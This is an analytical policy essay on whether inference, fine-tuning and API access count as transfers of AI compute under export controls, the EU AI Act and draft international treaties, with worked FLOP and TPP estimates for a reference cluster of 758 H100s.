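# Whether inference, fine-tuning and API access count as transfers of AI compute

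## What a customer gets when it rents AI compute

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips used to build and run artificial intelligence models. A company can buy these chips or rent time on someone else's, sending data and instructions to a data centre over a network and receiving the results the same way. If the data centre is in another country, the customer can use its chips without any chips crossing a border for customs to record.

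Rentals of this kind are common, and some are large. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that reportedly trained models for finance and science on about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The Chinese company Tencent struck a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 chips. When Tan wrote in May 2026, before the US remote-access rule of that November, American law allowed such rentals even if the chips were in the United States.

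A treaty that counts or limits AI compute has to address rented compute somehow. One option is a notification duty, which obliges a state to tell the other parties or an international body about each transfer. A transfer here means giving a foreign customer the use of AI compute, whether or not any hardware moves. "Use" is ambiguous because it could cover both a customer who trains a new model from scratch and one who types questions into a model that somebody else runs.

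### What the chips do in training and in inference

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training finds good values for the weights, and *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on large clusters, breaks it into three steps that repeat many times over:

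1. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the model and get its output.
2. In the backward pass, they work out how a small change in each weight would have changed the error in that output. These figures are the gradients.
3. In the optimisation step, they use the gradients to nudge every weight.

Inference, which means running a trained model to get answers, needs only the forward pass. The model produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats, without changing its weights.

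Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. It uses all three steps on enormous amounts of data and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training is any later training that changes the weights of an existing model. Fine-tuning is a type of post-training that repeats the same three steps on a smaller, chosen set of data. In reinforcement learning, the model first produces many attempts at a task, which is inference. A scoring system then rewards the good attempts, and the backward pass and update come last. A single reinforcement learning job therefore includes a lot of inference.

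The cost of each step follows from simple counting. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* gives the usual rule of thumb. A forward pass takes 2 FLOP per weight per token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes 4, because for each block of weights the chips must compute two sets of derivatives, one for the weights themselves and one to hand back to the previous layer, and each costs as much as the forward pass did. So:

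- inference ≈ 2 × weights × tokens
- training ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

For a model with 70 billion weights, that is 140 billion FLOP per token in inference and 420 billion in training. The rule omits the extra compute needed to relate tokens to one another in very long texts. It also omits the weight update, which adds little compute per token because it happens once per batch, and a recent training batch holds roughly 4 to 60 million tokens.

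Training and inference differ more sharply in how much memory they need. According to *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, training typically needs 16 bytes per weight, to hold the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages. Inference needs only the weights, at 2 bytes each. The 70-billion-weight model therefore takes 1,120 gigabytes to train and 140 to run. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so training requires at least fourteen chips and inference at least two, before counting the intermediate results that both also have to store.

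FLOP measures the size of a job, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. US export controls use a variant of the speed measure called total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies a chip's operations per second (in trillions) by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by bit length stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The reference cluster for the worked examples has 758 H100s, for a total of about 12 million TPP and a peak of 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. A full day at that peak would be about 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, though real jobs reach only part of the peak. Because TPP is a property of the hardware, a rental contract can state it exactly without indicating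 what the customer will compute.

### Three forms of rental

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US standards agency, sorts cloud services by how much the customer controls. Its categories predate the current AI boom but still fit fairly well.

**Raw capacity** is also called infrastructure as a service. The customer rents the machines and can "deploy and run arbitrary software" on them, including the operating system. It brings its own model or downloads one, holds the weights, and can copy them out when the rental ends. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), providers already collect the customer's identity and payment details, the hardware and hours it booked, power draw, traffic between machines, and in some cases routine readings from individual chips, called telemetry. By design, providers typically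 cannot inspect the customer's code or data. They can close an account at any time, but they cannot block only one objectionable model, because they do not know which model is running.

In **managed fine-tuning**, the middle case, the customer supplies data and the provider runs the training job. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* offers this for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The customer writes a short program on an ordinary computer. The program calls forward_backward to run the forward and backward passes, optim_step to update the weights, and sample to run inference. The customer can therefore direct the training in detail without direct access to the provider's chips, and can download the resulting weights to use elsewhere.

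Tinker trains a small set of additional weights for each customer and leaves the base model unchanged. According to Thinking Machines, this allows several training runs to share one pool of compute. No customer has its own cluster, so a provider required to report "the number of chips transferred" would have no obvious number to give, though it could still report the FLOP that each job used.

Other managed services keep the tuned model on the provider's systems. Bedrock, the model service of the cloud provider AWS, encrypts a custom model's files and lets the customer manage the master key. The terms of service, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Intellectual Property in Fine-Tuned Models and Custom Model Outputs*, make the customer the owner of the custom model, while AWS keeps all rights in the base model and its weights. That ownership may mean little outside Bedrock, since ConductAtlas notes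 that the clause does not fully address whether the customer can take the model elsewhere. OpenAI is leaving the fine-tuning business. A forum post, *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, quotes a company email saying that existing active customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027, and that their tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the base model. A customer does not hold a model in any sense that matters to a treaty if the provider decides when it stops running.

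**API access** gives the customer the least control. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. The provider chooses the model, holds the weights and runs the chips, and the customer receives only outputs. Every request passes through the provider's software, so the provider can log it in full if law and contract permit. Under AWS's terms for its coding tool Kiro since September 2026, abuse detection includes retention and possible human review of inputs and outputs for certain models, according to the change log kept by ConductAtlas. The provider can also refuse a single request or cut off the account.

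| | Raw capacity | Managed fine-tuning | API access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the software | Customer | Shared: customer picks data and often method, provider runs the training system | Provider |
| Who holds the weights | Customer | Depends on the service | Provider |
| What the provider can log | Identity, hardware, hours, power, network traffic | The same, plus base model, job size and training data | Every request and output |
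| What the provider can stop | The whole account | A single job | A single request |
| What the customer can keep | Weights and outputs | Tuned weights if the service allows download | Outputs |

The main difference between renting out compute and selling chips is that the provider can cut off access. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, point out that a provider sells computing power at a point in time and can shut it off at any stage, whereas an exporter loses control of a chip at the sale. Shutting off access prevents future use but can't recover weights that the customer has already copied out, so the last row of the table matters at least as much as the one above it.

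### Why neither the chips nor the contract settle the use

Forward and backward passes both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which AI chips do well. The same H100s can pretrain a model one month and serve it to the public the next. Heim and colleagues describe a rental as a compute budget, equal to the cluster's computing power multiplied by the length of the lease. The customer can use that budget for one large training run, several small ones, or running a finished model, and can switch between these uses partway through the lease.

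One form of rental can also be built on another. A company might rent raw capacity in another country, load an open-weight model onto it, and sell API access to customers in a third. The data centre's operator has then made one transfer of raw capacity, and its tenant has made thousands of small sales that the operator may know nothing about. Customers may not know much about the data centre either. According to Mell and Grance, cloud customers generally do not know exactly where their resources are, although they may be able to specify a country or a data centre.

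A small rental contract rules out large pretraining, but only if it covers all the compute the customer has. Tan judges that INF Tech's 2,300 chips would be enough to fine-tune frontier models (the most capable ones of the day) but orders of magnitude too few to train new ones. A customer could, however, split its work among several providers to keep each contract small. A large contract is less informative, because serving a popular model to millions of people also takes many chips. Still, Heim and colleagues think that a request for tens of thousands of chips joined by a fast network makes large-scale training much more likely and warrants a closer look.

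### What a notification would be for

No treaty in force imposes a duty to notify rentals of AI compute, and no such treaty looks close. In November 2026, verifiable limits on frontier AI were still only proposals, such as the one in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026). The same month, Mahmood (2026) wrote in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that Washington wanted a two-year lead before talking to Beijing. The purposes of such a duty therefore have to come from draft texts and proposals for national law.

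One purpose of tracking transfers is to keep declared totals accurate. Suppose state A declares 100,000 chips and state B declares 50,000, and a company in B rents 15,000 of A's. Both declarations are still right about where the chips are, but they are wrong about who can use them, because B can now use 65,000, 30% more than it declared. Rules about hardware do not cover this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, requires at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, domestic or international, and allows the treaty's technical body to demand chain-of-custody records. If "transfer" there means a change in the chips' location or custody, neither provision applies to a rental over a network.

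The other purpose is early warning. Heim and Egan advised the US Commerce Department to collect figures every six months on how much compute American providers were renting to each region, including rentals too small to raise concern individually. A sudden rise in small rentals to one country could mean that developers there were splitting up a big training run, or that they were sending minor jobs abroad to free their own chips for training. The second possibility is a problem for exempting inference from the start. If a state runs its chatbots on rented foreign chips and trains on the domestic chips this frees, the rental has helped the training even though none of it took place on the rented chips.

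A notification duty is weaker than a licensing rule, under which the provider must wait for permission that the state can refuse, or a ban, under which no permission is available. The rental goes ahead, perhaps after a short waiting period, and the other parties are told about it. The duty is stronger than record keeping, in which, as Heim and colleagues describe it, the provider stores information and hands it over only when an authority with legal power asks. These differences affect how broad the definition can be. Wrongly including a harmless rental in a licensing scheme may lose the provider a customer, while including it in a notification scheme means some paperwork and some loss of commercial privacy. That burden is tolerable for a few hundred large contracts but would be unreasonable for every API account in the world.

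### Capacity, activity or capability

The notice could cover the capacity rented, meaning the number of chips, their TPP and the number of months, whatever the customer does with them. Bills in the US Congress to control remote access come close to this view, since Tan describes them as treating remote use of a chip as equivalent to shipping it. The notice could instead cover activity, so that training triggers the duty and other uses do not, but then somebody has to find out whether the customer is training. Or it could cover the capability the customer ends up with, such as a new model or a large amount of skilled work done by an existing one.

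Experts have not agreed on terminology. Heim and Egan used "IaaS" for any remote access to AI chips, whatever the service model. A few months later, Heim and colleagues excluded services that offer ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, but added that the same oversight tools could still help if regulators wanted to cover those services.

Whether the duty attaches to capacity, training or capability changes the answer in ordinary cases. A foreign firm that rents the reference cluster for a year to run a downloaded model has plainly received capacity. If the duty attaches to training, the firm has received nothing notifiable. If it attaches to capability, the answer depends on how good the model is and how much work it does. The results nearly reverse for a firm that buys API access and trains its own model on the outputs, a practice called distillation. That firm has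 rented no identifiable chips, and the provider has performed only inference, yet the firm may end up with a much better model than it could have built alone.

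## How existing rules and draft treaties draw the line

Until November 2026, renting out computing power was not an export under US law, whatever the customer did with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, took this position on grid and cloud computing in a January 2009 advisory opinion and repeated it in 2014. The law firm Wiley gives the background in a November 2026 client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The Bureau counted it as an export when hardware or code left the country, or when someone abroad could download software. A foreign customer's use of commercial software on an American server was therefore not an export, as long as the customer received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

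So the opinions covered no workloads. They treated a year's use of thousands of chips the same as a single chatbot question, because the provider shipped the customer nothing in either case. A treaty that defined a transfer only as the movement of hardware or code would have the same result.

### Two early attempts to separate training from other uses

In January 2024 the Bureau proposed a rule much closer to a notification duty. Tim Fist, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, explains the plan in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch, 2024). American providers of rented infrastructure would have to verify their customers' identities and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have to tell the Commerce Department, within fifteen days, about any use of their service by or for a foreign person that "results or could result" in training a large model whose capabilities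 could aid malicious cyber activity. Each report would identify the customer and give the amount of compute, the expected start and end dates, and the measures protecting the model's weights.

This is an activity test, because training triggers the duty and running a model does not. The proposal also did not cover API access. Jordan Schneider, who wrote part of the same article, pointed out that US policy at the time did not stop OpenAI or Google from selling access to their models in China.

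The difficulty was deciding which training runs counted. The proposal's only firm technical figure was that the model should have "at least tens of billions of parameters", which describes the model's size rather than the compute used to train it. Pretraining a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 150,000 times less. Both runs meet the size criterion, so on a literal reading a provider might have to report both. Fist wanted a threshold that a provider could measure in advance, and thought total training compute was the only realistic candidate.

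The proposal also shows how a reporting duty can lead to restrictions on customers. The Commerce Department could order providers to restrict a particular customer, or every customer in a jurisdiction, after a pattern of malicious cyber activity. Providers would have 180 days to comply, and a restriction would lapse after 365 days unless the department extended it. States negotiating a treaty will probably ask whether its notices could be used to impose similar restrictions, and customers certainly will. Reporting also raises a commercial concern, because a French AI company might not want its American cloud provider, often a direct competitor, to collect details of its training methods for a report to the US government.

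The AI Diffusion Rule followed a year later and would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and new controls on some model weights. Under it, the government could approve a data-centre company in advance to receive chips, as a "validated end user". Applicants needed credible physical, cyber and personnel security and no ties to certain military users. The conditions published by the Bureau of Industry and Security allowed fine-tuning up to 25% of the operations used to train the original model, and expressly did not prohibit API access or renting out capacity for inference.

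No other text discussed here gives such a direct answer for all three. But the Bureau never enforced the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026, so there is no record of data centres trying to apply the 25% limit or dealing with a customer who refused to disclose how much training it was doing.

### The American rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026, as an interim final rule, which binds at once while the agency collects comments. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau says the rule brings controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

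The new section, 15 CFR 744.24, covers exports and re-exports of advanced chips, and transfers of them within a foreign country. The party making one needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips are for a data centre that will give a company from a listed country the use of a "significant" amount of computing power, whether directly or indirectly. The listed countries are Macau and those in Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo and include China. A company is from a listed country if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there, so a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese. The Bureau reviews applications case by case.

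"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The reference cluster of 758 H100s has 11,994,592 TPP, so one more chip would put it over the threshold. INF Tech's reported 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia would be well over it, at about 36 million TPP even if they were only as fast as H100s.

The threshold doesn't depend on the workload or how long the chips are used. TPP measures speed, so a thousand H100s count the same whether they are used for a weekend or for three years. The Bureau's explanation of the rule varies in how it describes what the Bureau hopes to prevent. The summary mentions only the ability of companies from the listed countries to train advanced models. The background section refers to computing power that can be used for "training or running" them, and lists weapons development, cyber-espionage, disinformation and the theft of algorithms. Most of these are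 uses of a finished model. The broader wording fits the threshold better, since a limit on chip speed covers inference whether or not the drafters had it in mind.

**How to add up the chips.** The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that the total can cover a single data centre or several linked ones. Data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This stops an operator from splitting one customer's chips among its own linked data centres. It does less about a customer who rents 700 H100s from each of two unrelated providers, because each provider sees only about 11 million of the customer's 22 million TPP.

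Another question is whether to add different customers' compute together. The Bureau's background section refers to access for "an entity", whereas Morrison Foerster describes compute provided to "companies" from the listed countries. If ten unrelated Chinese firms each rent 100 H100s in one data centre, each has about 1.6 million TPP, far below the threshold, while the ten together have nearly 16 million. A treaty using a capacity threshold would have to specify which total counts, based on what the notices are for. Correcting national totals requires adding up all customers' compute, whereas spotting one large project requires a separate total for each customer and its affiliates.

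The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online retailers and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show. The Bureau exempts these systems because it says they do not pose the same threat to national security.

This exemption is based on a system's function, with no stated distinction between training and inference, and a company has to train a recommender before it can run it. A data centre can apply the capacity threshold knowing only who the customer is and how many chips the customer has, but to apply the exemption, somebody has to establish what the chips are doing or take the customer's word for it.

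Mixed use makes this harder. A Chinese retailer might rent 1,000 H100s, half for recommendations and half for a language model. If the exempted half does not count, the retailer has about 7.9 million TPP and needs no licence. If any use outside the exemption makes all the chips count, it has 15.8 million. A treaty that borrowed the idea should specify how to count mixed use and how often the customer must confirm the split.

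A licence can be required long after the chips are sold. If an overseas data centre starts to provide significant compute to a company from a listed country, its owner, its operator or another party making the transfer must obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if whoever now has the chips took no part in the original transaction. The firm describes the control as covering transfers within a country that include a change from a permitted end use to a prohibited one. American law therefore already treats some changes of use as transfers, even when the hardware does not move.

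But "change of use" here mostly means a change in who the customer is or how much it gets. A Chinese company with 1,000 H100s that switches from inference to pretraining is above the threshold both before and after the switch. Nothing in the rule's description suggests that the switch itself triggers anything, although a licence could presumably carry conditions. The only workload change that clearly matters is one that ends an exemption, such as a retailer moving its chips from recommendations to a general language model.

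Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions".

**API access.** The rule's wording leaves open whether it covers a Chinese company that sends requests to somebody else's model. Several parts of the text favour a broad reading. Access may be "direct or indirect", the compute may be provided "to or for" the company, and the background section includes running models in its rationale. If a data centre set aside 1,000 H100s to answer one Chinese customer's requests, it would be hard to deny that it was providing compute for that customer.

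However, an API customer buys only outputs, and an ordinary shared service does not assign it particular chips. Wiley also concludes that the new rule materially narrows the Bureau's older view that using hosted software is not an export, but does not, on its face, entirely overturn it.

Whether a customer exceeds the threshold might depend on how its compute is measured. Suppose a provider serves a model from 10,000 H100s, and one Chinese company accounts for 10% of the work. The company has zero TPP if only dedicated chips count, but nearly 16 million, which is over the threshold, if its share of the work counts. The more natural reading seems to be that the rule excludes small API customers and might cover a large dedicated deployment, but a provider would want an official answer before relying on this.

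The term "indirect access" applies more clearly to reseller arrangements, such as when an operator rents chips to a firm in Singapore that rents them on to a Chinese group. The Bureau also expects data centres and chip exporters to check their customers thoroughly, including who owns them directly and indirectly.

The licence applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. A chip that an American company buys and installs in Virginia is not exported, re-exported or transferred abroad, so renting it to a Chinese customer appears to fall outside the new section. This is consistent with the Bureau's description of its concern as computing power in foreign data centres. The gap would be serious in a treaty, because the rentals a state is best placed to report are those from data centres on its own territory.

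There is also some dispute about how much of this is new. A licence requirement for chips that are "for" companies from the listed countries predates the AI Diffusion Rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance in May 2026 reminding exporters that it still applied. One could argue that chips bought to serve a single Chinese tenant were always "for" that tenant. Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments "significant but contestable". Much of the disagreement could be about what "for" means, which is a reason to define it in any treaty.

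The details may still change, as the Bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the aggregation method as key issues for companies to raise.

### A bill that names training

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would extend the export control statute to remote access. It was not yet law when Tan surveyed such bills in May. Its definition of remote access refers to risky uses of controlled items, including training certain AI models.

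The bill's definition lists harmful uses, whereas the November rule starts with an amount of capacity and exempts one harmless use. How far the bill would reach beyond training depends on whether the listed uses are examples or a complete list. If they are examples, an agency could argue that running a dangerous model is as risky as training one. If the list is complete, a foreign company could rent any number of chips to run models it had trained elsewhere. Treaty parties will probably disagree about what else belongs on the list if drafters use "such as" to keep the definition flexible.

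### The European rules on modified models

The European Union's AI Act also imposes a notification duty, but it applies to models rather than rentals. The provider of a general-purpose model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model's training passes 10^25 FLOP or the provider learns that it will. The provider is roughly the company that develops the model and puts it on the European market. The duty applies regardless of where the chips are or who owns them.

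Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider in its own right if its additional training uses more than one third of the compute that went into the original. Developers often keep that figure secret, so for a model in the most capable class, the guidelines let the modifier use a threshold of one third of 10^25 FLOP instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

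The test is similar in form to the 25% limit in the AI Diffusion Rule. In both, the allowance grows with the strength of the original model, which is a drawback for a treaty. A company that modifies a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can use 3.3 × 10^25 before it reaches the threshold, more than three times the amount that would require notification for a new model. A relative limit may be reasonable in product regulation, where the main aim is to decide which company should document the model and be responsible for it, but it makes much less sense as a measure of what a foreign customer has gained from rented chips.

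European law also counts some inference as training. The AI Act's recital on cumulative compute lists generating synthetic data alongside pretraining and fine-tuning. Synthetic data is training material produced by a model, using only forward passes. A model with 70 billion weights uses about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens of it. None of that compute would count if the model wrote the same number of tokens for ordinary users. The chips do identical work in both cases, so a provider of raw capacity could hardly apply this distinction without being told what the outputs are for.

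### What the draft treaties cover

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. It aims to halt the development of AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so its limits are far stricter than those in any national law. Its definitions are still useful to anyone drafting a more modest treaty.

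Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, and they name pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as examples. Three thresholds follow:

- Parties must report any training run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts.
- They must ban post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP.
- They must ban all training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

In the terms used for national rules, this reporting requirement is a licence rather than a notice. The party must submit an estimate of the compute and give the treaty's technical body access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors on site must then approve the run in writing, and the run may use only techniques on an approved list.

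The draft treaty sets a lower compute limit for post-training because of the models that already exist. By the paper's count, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025, and the weights of many were public. A treaty couldn't stop people from running those public models, but it could stop large modifications, so the draft treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training and caps it at 10^23 FLOP.

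The cap applies to each run, and neither the definitions nor the article on training contains a rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer could perhaps carry out a dozen runs of just under 10^22 FLOP each, none of them reportable, and exceed 10^23 FLOP in total. Inspectors might well count these as a single run, but it would be safer to write that rule into the text.

The draft also has a rule against undercounting operations on short numbers. A chip can do more operations per second when the numbers are shorter, so a developer might try to make a run look smaller by converting its short-number operations into fewer long ones. The draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the operations actually performed, whichever is higher.

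**Inference.** The draft has no FLOP limit on running models and is meant to let existing services such as ChatGPT continue. But any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s (about 253,000 TPP), including one used only for inference, must be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. The American threshold is 47 times higher. The technical body may also restrict the speed of connections between chips so that the chips can run models but not easily train them.

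Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly because of how long training would take. On optimistic assumptions, a cluster that size needs about a week to reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP. Someone could therefore exceed the reporting threshold on undeclared chips, but training a model large enough to be banned would be impractical.

The authors are lenient towards inference because the models of August 2025 did not seem capable enough to speed up the development of superintelligence by much. They accept that governments would have to control inference too if a model could cause catastrophic harm merely by running, or could automate a substantial part of AI development. They expect limits on inference to be harder to verify than a ban on training. Models have become far more capable since they wrote, so anyone who adopts the exclusion today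 has to justify it again.

The draft's definitions do not mention distillation, but they can apply to each of its steps. Training the new model on another model's outputs changes the new model's weights, so that step is a training run and its FLOP count toward the total. Generating the outputs changes no weights, and the draft, unlike the European rules, seems to leave that computation out. On this reading, generating a trillion tokens with the model in the earlier example would add nothing to the total, although it takes more FLOP than the whole post-training allowance.

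The draft could also restrict the use of such data through its rules on training methods. It defines "methods used to create frontier models" to include data generation but exclude methods, such as prompting, that do not change a trained model's parameters. Runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only approved techniques, so the technical body could refuse to approve training on another model's outputs. Developers need no approval for smaller runs.

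The draft's restrictions on chip sales to countries outside the agreement do not stop those countries from renting chips in member countries. The authors rely on monitoring at the data centre to catch forbidden training by these tenants. They add that the parties could also ban outsiders from renting chips or from using models through APIs. They list these bans as separate options, which suggests that they do not see API access as just another form of chip rental.

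Parties may not assist forbidden research, including by hosting it or providing controlled chips. The commentary gives the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. The aim is to hold each state responsible for its part. The same approach could determine who has to report under a notification duty when a rental passes through several countries.

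Few proposals go into this much detail about modifications. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that only four set any compute thresholds. One is the draft by Scher and colleagues. The others, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The four proposals without thresholds are mainly about verification.

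| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Post-training | Cluster speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No separate limit | No figure |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Ban above 10^23 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence if the change increases capability | Licence above 10^17 FLOP per second, ban above 10^19 |
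| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | No separate limit | Licence above 10^18 FLOP per second, ban above 10^20 |

Only one of the eight proposals has a numerical limit on post-training. Miotti and colleagues instead require a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, with no FLOP figure. That is in principle closer to what a treaty is meant to control, but a developer would need to predict the effect of its training before starting. Scher and colleagues would also have preferred to limit capabilities, but chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do.

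The proposals' thresholds for banning training differ by a factor of 1,000, and their rules for the reference cluster also differ. With a peak of 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second, the cluster is above Miotti and colleagues' licensing threshold, below Aguirre's, and 47 times the size at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring.

None of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare clearly restricts cloud access for countries outside the agreement. They credit only the draft by Scher and colleagues with such a restriction, but its commentary mentions this only as something the parties could do. Five of the proposals include some reporting of compute use, and two would require providers to verify their customers' identities. A duty to give notice of rentals could combine these provisions, but it would still need a definition of a transfer.

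Fixed thresholds will also become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^24 in three years. Their draft lets the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately if delay would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, approves it.

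### Capacity, activity and exempted use

The texts treat the same rental differently. The table covers the four most detailed ones. Its European column concerns the model's developer rather than the owner of the chips.

| Workload | 2024 US proposal | November 2026 US rule | EU rules | Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Report if the model is large and potentially dangerous | Licence above 12 million TPP | Notify above 10^25 FLOP | Approval above 10^22 FLOP, ban above 10^24 |
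| Fine-tuning | Unclear | Licence above 12 million TPP | Modifier becomes a provider above one third of the original compute | Approval above 10^22 FLOP, ban above 10^23 |
| Inference on rented chips | Not covered | Licence above 12 million TPP, except recommenders | Counts only if it produces training data | Allowed, with monitoring above 16 H100s |
| API access | Not covered | Open | Not covered as such | Allowed, though parties could bar outsiders |

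The thresholds for fine-tuning a model can differ by a factor of 100, even though they all count the compute spent on changing the weights. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a company fine-tuning it would need approval at 10^22 FLOP and would reach the ban at 10^23. The AI Diffusion Rule's allowance would have ended at 7.5 × 10^23, and the European test would make the company a provider at 10^24.

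These texts use three kinds of test. Some are based on capacity, such as the 12 million TPP threshold, and others on activity, such as training above a certain number of FLOP. The third kind exempts certain uses, such as recommenders, from a broad duty. Scher and colleagues use all three. Capacity determines which clusters inspectors watch, activity determines what the developer may do there, and the technical body can grant exceptions for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

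The tests need different evidence, available at different times. The parties to a rental know its capacity when they sign the contract. They may also know the intended activity, but they can only estimate a training run's total FLOP until it finishes, and a provider of raw capacity may not see the run at all. An exemption depends on a claim about purpose that somebody has to renew or check throughout the rental.

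The two tests also differ when the provider doesn't know what a customer is doing. Suppose a foreign customer rents 1,000 H100s and refuses to say what they are for. Under a pure activity test, the provider knows of no training to report, so it doesn't report the rental unless it can find out more. Under a capacity test with exemptions, it reports the rental by default, and the customer has to justify any exemption. How often a pure activity test would miss a training run depends on how well providers can recognise one from the outside.

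## Estimating what pretraining and inference give the customer

Telling training apart from inference is worth the trouble only if training gives the customer a good deal more. Three questions help to compare workloads:

1. How much computation does the customer use?
2. What does it keep when the rental ends?
3. Who can cut it off, and how quickly?

Suppose a foreign customer rents the reference cluster of 758 H100s as raw capacity and could use it for either purpose.

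### Pretraining on the reference cluster

The length of the lease limits the computation:

- FLOP used = peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that goes into arithmetic the model needs. The chips lose the rest to faults and to waiting for data from memory or from each other. A well-run pretraining job on chips joined by a fast network might reach 40%. At 40%, the reference cluster does about 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, or 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP per day.

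The rule for training, 6 × parameters × tokens, counts only the active parameters of a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides most of its weights into blocks called experts and sends each token through a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 127 days on the reference cluster. The idle experts still take up memory. At 16 bytes per weight, the whole model needs nearly 11 terabytes during training, which fits in the cluster's roughly 60 terabytes.

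The table gives the time the cluster would need to reach three totals.

| Assumption | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 30% utilisation | 12 hours | 51 days | 14 years |
| 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 9 hours | 39 days | 10.6 years |
| 16-bit, 50% utilisation | 7 hours | 31 days | 8.5 years |
| 8-bit, 40% utilisation | 5 hours | 19 days | 5.3 years |

All four rows assume that the cluster runs day and night. The last row also assumes that the whole job uses 8-bit numbers, on which an H100 is twice as fast. Some steps need more bits, so the real saving is smaller. Switching format doesn't change the cluster's TPP.

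*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The reference cluster could match either total in five to seven months. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, 10^24 FLOP would cost about $1.4 million in rent. A customer with this cluster could therefore pretrain a useful model, but nothing near the largest. The cluster would need a decade to reach 10^26 FLOP, which Heim and Egan supported as a reporting threshold in December 2023 because no model had yet reached it.

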